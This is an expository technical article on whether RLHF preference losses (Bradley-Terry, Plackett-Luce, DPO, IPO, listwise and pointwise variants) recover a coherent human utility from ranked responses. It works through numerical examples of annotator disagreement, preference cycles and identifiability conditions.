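# Whether preference losses over several responses recover a coherent human utility

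## What would it mean to recover a human utility from rankings?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators compare several responses to the same prompt and indicate which they prefer. Developers use these preferences to fit a reward model, which gives every response a number, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still assign each response a number, at least implicitly.

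A *score* is the number a trained model gives a response, and sorting responses by score produces a ranking. A *utility* is a number that is supposed to represent how much a person, or a population, values the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, presents the score, or reward, as a latent utility, meaning a hidden quantity that one infers from people's choices. Training always produces scores, but they are utilities only under certain conditions, which depend on the people, the data and the training loss (the measure of error that training minimizes).

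### One prompt, three responses

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how users' values can conflict. Suppose there are three candidate responses. Response A is secular and talks about the time healing takes, Response C offers the comfort of the user's faith, and Response B does a little of each.

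The simplest judgement is a pairwise comparison, in which an annotator sees responses A and B and picks A. A full ranking, say A over B over C, contains three such pairs, and splitting a ranking into its pairs is called rank breaking. OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

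An annotator can also pick only the best of the three. If she picks A, we know that she prefers A to both B and C, but not which of B and C she prefers. Zhang and colleagues collected such choices, each among four responses, in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries.

Ratings carry the most detail. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants place each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. Ratings of 80, 70 and 20 for A, B and C give the ranking A over B over C, but the ranking isn't enough to recover the ratings. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating is harder and therefore noisier, and that one person's 70 need not mean the same as another's.

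### From utilities to choices

All the comparison data involve a *preference probability*. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define it as the chance that an annotator randomly drawn from the population prefers one given response to another. If 73 out of 100 annotators would pick A over B, the preference probability of A over B is 0.73.

A preference probability belongs to a pair, whereas a utility belongs to a single response. Nine responses have 36 preference probabilities and only nine utilities, so squeezing the former into the latter takes a substantial assumption. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, originally a way to rate players from the results of their matches:

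P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is the utility, and the formula means that the log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's utility minus B's. If A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.73 each, and A beats C with probability 0.88. The first two probabilities determine the third because Bradley-Terry assumes that odds multiply along a chain, an assumption that real preferences need not satisfy.

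*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result is the psychologist Thurstone's model. The assumed spread of this difference therefore sets the unit of a Bradley-Terry utility, so a gap of 1 means that the response with higher utility is chosen 73% of the time.

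The *Plackett-Luce model* extends this to rankings. The annotator picks a best response, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(utility), then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. With utilities 2, 1 and 0, response A comes first with probability 0.67, B with 0.24 and C with 0.09. Once A is chosen, B beats C with probability 0.73, so the complete ranking A over B over C has probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. The reverse ranking has probability 0.02, and the model never gives any ranking a probability of zero.

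### The loss in training and the loss one cares about

A developer wants a ranking with few ordering mistakes. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) define the *target loss* for a single comparison as 1 if the scores put the two responses in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Summed over all the comparisons, this loss is the *pairwise disagreement*, the number of comparisons that a ranking contradicts. The developer can't train on this number directly because a small change in the scores usually leaves it the same, so the gradient is usually zero.

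Developers therefore minimise a smooth *surrogate loss*. A common choice is log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B:

| Score of A minus score of B | Target loss | Surrogate loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

The mistake disappears between the first row and the second, but the surrogate loss hardly changes. Most of its decrease comes later, when the target loss can't fall any further. This is harmless with one pair, but with many conflicting pairs, training may leave some in the wrong order in exchange for larger gaps on others.

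*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) uses a definition in which a surrogate loss is *consistent*, or calibrated, if driving it to its minimum also drives the target loss to its minimum, for every distribution of the data. Consistency has little to do with utility. A consistent surrogate yields scores that sort the responses well according to the target loss, but the sizes of the gaps between those scores might still mean nothing.

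### Levels of recovery

"Recovering a utility" can thus mean several things, from demanding to modest. Keep the true utilities at 2, 1 and 0:

| What the scores get right | Example of scores for A, B, C |
| --- | --- |
| Utility differences | 7, 6, 5 |
| Ordering only | 2, 1.9, 0 |
| Top response only | 2, 0, 1 |

The first row is the best anyone can do, because adding 5 to every score changes no difference and hence no preference probability. Comparisons therefore can't reveal the absolute level. OpenAI chose a level by shifting its reward model so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that comparisons ground utilities only among items connected by some chain of comparisons. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, nothing in the data determines whether a given poem is worth more than a given program. Since annotators normally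 compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. A neural network still outputs scores that look comparable across prompts, but that comparability comes from how the network generalises.

How much of the utility we need to recover depends on how we will use it. Sun and colleagues argue that the ordering is enough, because a reward model is meant to pick out good responses, and any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same ones. That is right for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, since she only needs the model to rank the best response first.

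The case for recovering only the ordering is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the differences between scores also matter. The standard version rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model. Its optimum makes each response's probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly scores affect the result. If responses A, B and C start out equally likely and β = 1, the true utilities 2, 1 and 0 give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The scores 2, 1.9 and 0 have the same ordering but give 49%, 44% and 7%. Changing β won't fix this, because it multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor.

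### Whose utility, and what kind

Economists and philosophers have argued for a century over whether differences in utility mean anything. *Ordinal* utility represents only an order. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent those preferences equally well. *Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the size of the gaps between the numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Pareto wanted social scientists to use only ordinal comparisons because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used choices between gambles to formally represent the size of a preference.

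Bradley-Terry derives cardinal utilities from how often people choose one response over another. This frequency measures the intensity of a preference only if choices become less reliable as preferences get weaker, in the particular way the model assumes. A person who finds A very slightly better than B might still pick A every time. Her preference probability would then be 1 and the log-odds infinite, so no finite pair of Bradley-Terry utilities would fit her choices.

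Even one person's choices are imperfect evidence of what that person wants. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, lists habit, fatigue and context among the things that can lead people to choose something other than what they want. For example, an annotator's rankings at the end of a long session may mostly reflect fatigue.

"Utility" is ambiguous when there are many people. Each annotator may have her own utility, but a population has one only after somebody decides how to combine them, for instance by averaging. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a simple case where the average utility and the fitted utility have opposite signs. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1 relative to the alternative, and the other 30% value it at −10. The average is −2.3, so by this standard the population is better off with the alternative. But if each person chooses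 with Bradley-Terry noise, the option still wins about 51% of comparisons, because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares. A single Bradley-Terry utility fitted to those comparisons is therefore positive.

### Three causes of failure

When scores fail to match a utility, the cause may be too little data or too weak a model. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard for chatbots, where 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to generalise from similar responses. The candidates may also be too alike. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60 to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from a language model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first. If annotators are never shown a response, adding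 more annotators won't reveal that some people want it. More and better data, or a more capable model, can fix these failures.

The loss itself may prevent us from recovering a utility. Duchi and colleagues proved that many common surrogate losses for pairwise data are inconsistent, even when the data contain little noise. Minimizing such a loss may not produce the best ranking, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Some ranking goals also don't reduce to one utility per item. Calauzènes and Usunier, in *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, give the example of a search for "jaguar", where some users mean the animal and others the car. A good list mixes the two, so the value of another page about cars depends on the pages above it.

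There may also be no single utility to recover. One person's preferences can form a *preference cycle*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments who prefers A to B for A's red ball, B to C for B's green ball, and C to A for C's blue ball. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A cycle can also arise across people whose individual preferences are coherent. If a third of annotators rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

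When people disagree, training still assigns a number to every response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that this number reflects an aggregation rule, a way of settling the disagreement, rather than a neutral "human preference". Developers in effect choose this rule when they choose the loss, the labels and the pairs to compare. Two notions from voting theory help describe such rules. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. A response's *Borda score* is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses.

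### The two-camp example

A small invented population shows the problem without any cycle. Return to the three replies to the grieving user, and suppose that 52% of annotators rank A over B over C, while 48% rank C over B over A. Everyone is coherent and nobody makes mistakes. The pairwise majorities are:

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 52% | 48% |
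| A against C | 52% | 48% |
| B against C | 52% | 48% |

A is the Condorcet winner, but 48% of the population ranks it last. B is everyone's second choice. A single utility nearly fits the table, but not exactly. A beats B 52 to 48 and B beats C 52 to 48, so under Bradley-Terry A should beat C 54 to 46, but the actual split is 52 to 48.

The example contains more disagreement than most real data. Two annotators drawn from it at random agree on a given pair about 50% of the time, against roughly 73% for the labelers who trained InstructGPT. When Zhang and colleagues measured which values people preferred in responses, they found one cluster around the balanced position, with substantial minorities on every side, rather than two opposing blocs. The example is still useful because neither noise nor a shortage of data can explain why different losses, trained on these same rankings, will lead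 to different answers about which response is best.

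## How does each loss turn several ranked responses into a training signal?

Suppose an annotator ranks the three replies to the grieving user from best to worst as A, B, C, and a half-trained model scores them 1, 2 and 0. The model correctly puts C last but reverses A and B. Training changes the scores in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The *push* on a response is the rate at which the loss falls as that response's score rises. A positive push raises the score and a negative push lowers it. Different losses push these three scores quite differently, even with the same ranking.

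### Splitting the ranking into pairs

The standard pairwise loss is the logistic loss from the previous section, log(1 + exp(−(s(w) − s(l)))), where s(w) is the score of the preferred response and s(l) that of the rejected one. This is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice, so minimising it fits the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. In the example, the loss is 1.31 for A over B, 0.31 for A over C and 0.13 for B over C, an average of 0.58. The first loss is the largest because the model wrongly scores B above A.

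OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model on this average over all pairs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shuffling the pairs into one dataset made the model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated. OpenAI therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one training example. This also saved computation, because nine responses need only nine runs of the reward model instead of one for each of the 36 pairs. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would contribute six times as many terms as a prompt with four.

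A developer can also keep just one pair from each ranking. Pairing the best response with the worst gives A over C, with a loss of 0.31. This pair leaves out B, so it can't show that the model has A and B in the wrong order. Whether best-worst pairs can still recover a utility depends on how the rankings arise. Pairing the best response with a random other one gives A over B half the time and A over C the other half, for an expected loss of 0.81. This will eventually correct the mistake, but it never compares B with C. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes sampling a single pair as common practice and reports that using every pair from a list of eight responses worked better.

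### What the score is in DPO

A reward model outputs its score directly. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues removed the reward model and trained the language model itself on the logistic loss. In their method, DPO, the score of a response y is:

s(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it. The reference is usually the same model before preference training, so the score, a scaled log-ratio of the two probabilities, measures how much more likely training has made the response.

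This formula follows from the optimum of the reinforcement learning objective in the previous section:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(u(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This β is the inverse of the one in the previous section, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.) Solving for the utility gives:

u(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

At the optimum, the score equals the utility minus a constant that depends on Z. Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the logistic loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

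When training starts, the model and the reference are identical and every score is zero. Later, the response with the highest score may not be the one the model is most likely to write. If training raises A's probability from 1% to 4% and B's from 50% to 60%, A has the higher score, but the model still writes B fifteen times as often. The scores can also be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a score of 1 means that the trained model is e^20, or about 485 million, times more likely than the reference to produce that exact response.

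Each pair's gradient is proportional to the probability that the current scores give to the wrong order. In the example, this probability is 0.73 for A and B but only 0.12 for B and C. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

### Hinge and squared losses

The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, however large the gap already is. Two alternatives change this. The hinge loss, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied to human feedback, is:

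max(0, δ − (s(w) − s(l)))

Once the preferred response leads by the margin δ, the pair has no further effect. With δ = 1, the misordered pair in the example has a loss of 2 and the other two pairs have none. SLiC-HF scores each response by its log-probability, with no reference model, though a later variant uses DPO's log-ratio. Zhao and colleagues sampled eight summaries of each document and had a ranking model run a knockout tournament between them. The tournament produced seven of the 28 possible pairs, so their method discards most of the comparisons before applying the loss.

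In 2024, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed a squared loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). With scores defined as in DPO, it is, up to a constant factor:

(s(w) − s(l) − 1/2)²

IPO was designed to reduce overfitting. If A wins every recorded comparison, DPO's logistic loss pushes A's probability towards 1, however strong the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In a test with three abstract options, one comparison for each pair ranked A over B over C. DPO always converged to choosing A every time, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong.

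The drawback, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, is that every pair has the same target gap, whether the preferred response is much better or only slightly better. A full ranking can't meet this target for all its pairs, because gaps of 1/2 between A and B and between B and C would put A and C 1 apart. The best compromise for these three responses puts neighbours 1/3 apart.

The table gives the average loss and pushes for the five pairwise options, using the example scores of 1, 2 and 0. Only the directions of the pushes are comparable between different loss formulas.

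| Loss | Average loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, all pairs | 0.58 | +0.33 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Logistic, best against worst | 0.31 | +0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Logistic, best against random other | 0.81 | +0.50 | −0.37 | −0.13 |
| Hinge, all pairs | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Squared, all pairs | 1.58 | +0.67 | −2.00 | +1.33 |

The squared loss raises the score of C, the response the annotator ranked last, because B leads C by 2, far more than the target. The loss penalises that excess exactly as much as it penalises scoring A and B in the wrong order.

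The logistic and squared losses are more alike early in training. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that any smooth convex pairwise loss that initially favours the preferred response behaves like a squared loss while the gaps are near zero. For the logistic loss, the equivalent target gap is 2. DPO starts with every gap at zero, so its first steps resemble those of a squared loss with a larger target.

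### Keeping the ranking whole

Listwise losses use the ranking as a single observation. The main one is the negative log of the Plackett-Luce probability:

P(A over B over C) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C))) × exp(s(B)) / (exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C)))

At scores of 1, 2 and 0, the first choice has probability 0.24 and contributes 1.41 to the loss. The second has probability 0.88 and contributes 0.13, for a total loss of 1.53.

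Rafailov and colleagues also derived a DPO version of this loss by using the log-ratio as the score. For that to work, the unknown constant β log Z must cancel at both stages. Call it c and add it to all three scores. At the first stage, the numerator and each term of the denominator grow by the same factor, exp(c), which therefore divides out. A then leaves the list, but c stays the same because it belongs to the prompt and not to any response. At the second stage the same factor divides out of the two remaining terms. With K responses this happens at every stage, and with two responses the loss is ordinary DPO, as Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, also show. (Their own contribution is a version that allows for errors in the ranking.)

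The pushes are +0.76 on A, −0.55 on B and −0.21 on C. C therefore receives 28% of the downward push, compared with 39% when the logistic loss is averaged over all pairs. At the first stage, B and C both compete with A, and most of the downward push falls on B because its score is higher than C's.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, trained language models on the same staged loss under the name PRO. Their score is the average log-probability per token, with no reference model, and they add a term that trains the model to imitate the top response. They evaluated a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a separate reward model as the judge:

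| Training rankings | DPO | PRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two responses | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Three, including one from Alpaca | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Three, including one from ChatGPT | 64.1 | 68.0 |

These results are weak evidence for listwise training. With two responses, the Plackett-Luce loss has the same form as the logistic loss, so PRO's lead in the first row must come from its different score or its imitation term. With three responses, PRO wins once and narrowly loses once. Liu and colleagues call the objective behind PRO ineffective compared with other listwise losses.

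The Plackett-Luce loss needs a complete ranking without ties. If the annotator only picks the best response, a developer can keep the first stage and drop the rest, which gives the best-of-K softmax:

−log(exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C))))

In the example, the loss is 1.41. The push on B becomes −0.67 instead of −0.55, because the loss no longer rewards B for beating C. The method goes back at least to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *STAIF* (2026) uses it with DPO scores to train models on complex instructions, contrasting one good response with several bad ones.

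### Weighting pairs by how much they matter

All the losses so far use only the order of the responses. To illustrate the problem, Liu and colleagues compare two lists of quality labels, (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The ranking is the same, so each of these losses gives both lists the same value, even though getting the order wrong matters much more for the first list.

Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's logistic loss by a weight. The weight comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of search results that gives most credit for putting good items near the top. For responses i and j with quality labels ψ, the weight is:

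|2^ψ(i) − 2^ψ(j)| × |1/log(1 + rank(i)) − 1/log(1 + rank(j))|

The model's current scores determine the ranks, so in the example B is first, A second and C third. Each pair's weight is how much DCG would change if the two responses swapped places. With the first list of labels for A, B and C, the weights are 0.30 for A and B, 0.18 for A and C, and 0.29 for B and C, and the total loss is 0.50. With the second list, the total loss is 0.009, about 55 times smaller.

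A ranking doesn't contain these labels. Liu and colleagues mostly took them from a model trained on human comparisons, which estimated the chance that each of eight responses would beat each of the others. A response's label was its average chance of winning, which is essentially its Borda score according to that model. When they trained directly on human rankings, they counted each win as 1 and each loss as 0. A, B and C would then get labels of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which add no information to the order. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) optimises a normalised version of DCG. It also takes its labels from a reward model and acknowledges that the resulting judgements may not match those of real people.

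### Ties and sets

Annotators may also have no preference between some responses. If an annotator says that A and B are both better than C but doesn't order A and B, the probability of this judgement under Plackett-Luce is the sum of the probabilities of two rankings, A over B over C and B over A over C. If ten unordered responses were all better than C, the sum would include about 3.6 million rankings.

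Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, address this problem for recommender systems, where a user may have liked several items without ranking them. Their loss for k liked items is, up to a constant:

−(sum of the liked items' scores) + k × log(sum of exp(score) over all items)

This loss corresponds to drawing k items at random, with replacement, and getting each liked item exactly once. Zhu and colleagues prove that it is never lower than the exact Plackett-Luce loss, and that the bound on the difference tightens as the items the user did not like gain weight. With a single liked item, the loss reduces to the best-of-K softmax.

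*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, which instead represents the judgements as a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Each response that beats at least one other gets a softmax over itself and the responses it beats, and the loss is the average negative log-probability of these winners. Tied responses have no arrow between them, so the tie adds nothing to the loss. For a complete ranking of K responses, this is the Plackett-Luce loss divided by K − 1. When the responses fall into tiers, computation grows only linearly with the number of responses.

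The three approaches give different signals when A and B are both better than C:

| Loss | Value | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Plackett-Luce | 0.35 | +0.25 | +0.06 | −0.31 |
| Mult-DPO | 1.12 | +0.51 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| GraphDPO | 0.22 | +0.13 | +0.06 | −0.19 |

Mult-DPO lowers B's score even though the annotator approved of B. Two random draws are most likely to produce A once and B once when A and B have equal probability, so the loss pulls their scores together. But the annotator said only that both were better than C, not that they were equally good. This matters little if the goal is only to separate good items from bad ones, but it is a reason not to interpret the gaps between good items as differences in utility.

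For short lists, the approximation may be unnecessary. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact sum efficiently by reusing results for subsets of the responses. In its coding experiments, with eight programs per prompt, this added less than 0.1% to training time. The comparisons come from automatic tests, where one program beats another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. The method also works for human judgements. If an annotator given responses A, B and C says only that A is better than C, the sum reduces to the logistic loss for that pair, and B's score has no effect.

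### Scoring one response at a time

Pointwise losses need no comparisons. The simplest is regression, which minimises the squared difference between each response's score and its rating. If the ratings of 80, 70 and 20 from the previous section are rescaled to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and the scores are 1, 2 and 0, the loss is 0.04 + 1.69 + 0.04 = 1.77. Training lowers A's score from 1 towards 0.8, even though A has the highest rating. Adding a constant to every score changes this loss, so the prompt-level constant no longer cancels. Regression uses the sizes of the ratings, but it doesn't use the fact that the same annotator rated all three responses.

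*KTO* (2024), short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, only needs an approval or rejection of each response. With r as the log-ratio from DPO (before multiplying by β) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a form of the loss that is equivalent to:

- For an approved response: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
- For a rejected response: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

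Here z₀ is a reference point, and the two λs let a developer weight approvals and rejections differently. Suppose the annotator approves A and B and rejects C. With β and both λs equal to 1 and z₀ = 0.5, the losses are 0.38, 0.18 and 0.38. Training raises both A and B, and the data don't show that they are in the wrong order. But KTO can use data with only one response per prompt, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chatbot.

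Ignoring which responses were paired can reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues turned each human comparison into one "good" and one "bad" example and trained a pointwise model on them. Its predictions matched 71.3% of held-out comparisons, against 73.2% for a model that took both responses as input together. This comparison doesn't test which utilities pointwise labels can recover.

### Which losses are in use

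The InstructGPT loss dates from 2022; SLiC-HF, DPO and PRO from 2023; and LiPO, IPO and KTO from 2024. More recent work from companies still starts from the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce losses. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025), a note from Meta Superintelligence Labs, describes reward modelling and DPO as modern alignment tools that rest on Plackett-Luce assumptions. GraphDPO, from Amazon, and Mult-DPO, partly from Netflix, both extend pairwise DPO. But these are research papers, and they don't establish which losses companies use for the models they release.

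*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) reports that developers often use GRPO-style (Group Relative Policy Optimization) methods to train agents that act over many steps. GRPO also samples several responses to a prompt, but it gives each one a numerical reward and compares that reward with the group's average. If the reward comes from an automatic test, that stage uses no human ranking. If it comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons, the gaps between that model's scores directly affect how strongly GRPO favours one response over another.

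## If one utility produced the rankings, do the losses find it?

The logistic and Plackett-Luce losses recover the utilities, up to a constant for each prompt, if there are enough comparisons, all annotators share one fixed utility for each response, and they disagree only because of noise of the kind the model assumes. But a developer who splits rankings into pairs can lose this guarantee by choosing the wrong pairs.

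### The loop condition

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal u(A) − u(B). Adding up the log-odds around a loop, from A to B to C and back to A, gives:

(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0

In the sum around any loop, each utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can set A's utility to 0 and find any other response's utility by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from A. Two chains to the same response form a loop, so they give the same utility.

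| A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum of log-odds around the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.08 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.08 |

Only the first row fits a Bradley-Terry utility. The second row fails even though its majorities rank the responses in a consistent order. The third row, the two-camp example, fails narrowly. The last row fails because its preferences form a cycle.

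Nine responses give 28 independent loop conditions, because eight utility gaps must determine all 36 log-odds. But reward-modelling data typically have only one comparison per response and so contain no loops. With no loop conditions to violate, a utility always fits the preference probabilities.

### Drawing winners and losers independently

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study datasets in which each record lists a prompt, a winner and a loser. They prove that a Bradley-Terry utility fits the data exactly if and only if each response can be given a positive number h such that the ratio of "A beats B" records to "B beats A" records is h(A)/h(B). The utility is then log h. These ratios multiply to 1 around any loop of responses, which is the loop condition again.

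They also describe a process that always produces such data. For each prompt, it draws the winner from one distribution and, independently, the loser from another. Suppose the winner is A, B or C with probability 50%, 30% and 20%, and the loser with probability 20%, 30% and 50%. "A beats B" then makes up 15% of the draws and "B beats A" 6%, so the odds of A over B are 2.5. The odds of B over C are also 2.5, and those of A over C are 6.25, which is 2.5 squared. In general, a response's score is the log of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser.

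Conversely, if a utility fits, some independent process has the same preference probabilities, but the data may not have come from such a process. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, and each response sometimes wins and sometimes loses. A utility fits because there is no loop. But independently drawn winners and losers would sometimes pair A with C, so the winners and losers in these data aren't independent.

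Pukdee and colleagues propose checking whether the preferred and rejected responses are independent to diagnose whether Bradley-Terry fits. If a developer makes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, for instance, the two are strongly dependent, and Bradley-Terry may fit badly. Given the example above, dependence suggests a bad fit but doesn't prove it.

A developer can also guarantee independence by taking winners from a "good" generator and losers from a separate "bad" one. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, but the fitted utility only measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to write a given response. Because nobody compared the responses, the perfect fit doesn't show that the utility reflects human preferences.

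### What the fit recovers

To see why the logistic loss works, consider one pair. Annotators prefer A with probability p, and the model scores A higher than B by d. The expected loss is:

p log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(d))

Its slope is 1/(1 + exp(−d)) − p, which is zero when d equals log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. So each pair's loss is lowest when the score gap equals the log-odds, and the loop condition is exactly what allows all the pairs to get there at once. Pukdee and colleagues prove the general version. Apart from a constant, the loss is an average of the mismatch between the true preference probabilities and the model's, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by how often annotators compare each pair. If a utility fits, the mismatch can reach zero, and the weights don't matter. (They do when no utility fits, as the next section explains.)

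The other pairwise losses have different minima, even for a single pair:

| Preference probability | Logistic | Squared, target 1/2 | Hinge, margin 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 2 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.993 | 5 | 0.49 | 1 |

The squared loss is minimized at a gap of p − 1/2, so it compresses large utility gaps. The hinge loss gives the same gap whatever the size of the majority. Both put the two responses in the right order, but only the logistic loss recovers the size of the gap.

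Even the logistic loss determines each prompt's utilities only up to an additive constant. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, fix such a constant by making the utilities sum to zero.

The size of the noise still sets the unit of utility. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe the noise that Plackett-Luce adds to each utility as standard Gumbel, a skewed bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28. If the real noise is twice as large, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same choice probabilities as utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 with standard noise, and the fit returns the second set. More data won't help, because we can't tell from rankings alone whether annotators are careless with strong preferences or careful with weak ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning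 with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, mention dividing the utilities by a "temperature" to allow for this, but they set it to 1. If annotators are noisier on some prompts than on others, the unit also varies by prompt.

### The comparisons must connect the responses

If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, as in the earlier example, the data don't determine how the utilities of poems compare with those of code. Hajek and colleagues show that the lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimator is then infinite.

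Connecting all the responses is enough with unlimited data, but a finite dataset can still give infinite scores. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) proves that the fitted scores are finite exactly when a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. A single ranking never satisfies this. If one annotator ranks A over B over C, nothing has beaten A, so the loss keeps falling as A's score rises. For a prompt with only one ranking, a reward model's finite scores therefore also depend on how the network generalises from other prompts and on when the developer stops training.

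The accuracy of the estimated utilities also depends on which pairs annotators compare. Suppose there are nine responses of nearly equal utility and a budget of 3,200 comparisons. If annotators compare only neighbours in a chain, 400 times per pair, the estimated gap between two neighbours has a standard error of 0.1. Errors accumulate along the chain, so the gap between its ends has a standard error of 0.28. If annotators instead spread the comparisons evenly over all 36 pairs, every gap has a standard error of 0.1. Hajek and colleagues prove that assigning items to annotators at random is close to the best possible design.

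Zhu and colleagues analyse models that score a response by a weighted sum of known features, such as the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer. The data determine the weights only along directions in feature space in which the compared responses differ. If both responses in every pair have the same length, for instance, no number of comparisons will reveal how length affects utility.

Poor coverage can also lead to a bad choice of response. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which picking the one with the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 utility on average, however large the dataset. They propose pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of responses that the data cover poorly. They see the usual penalty for drifting from the original model as a practical form of pessimism.

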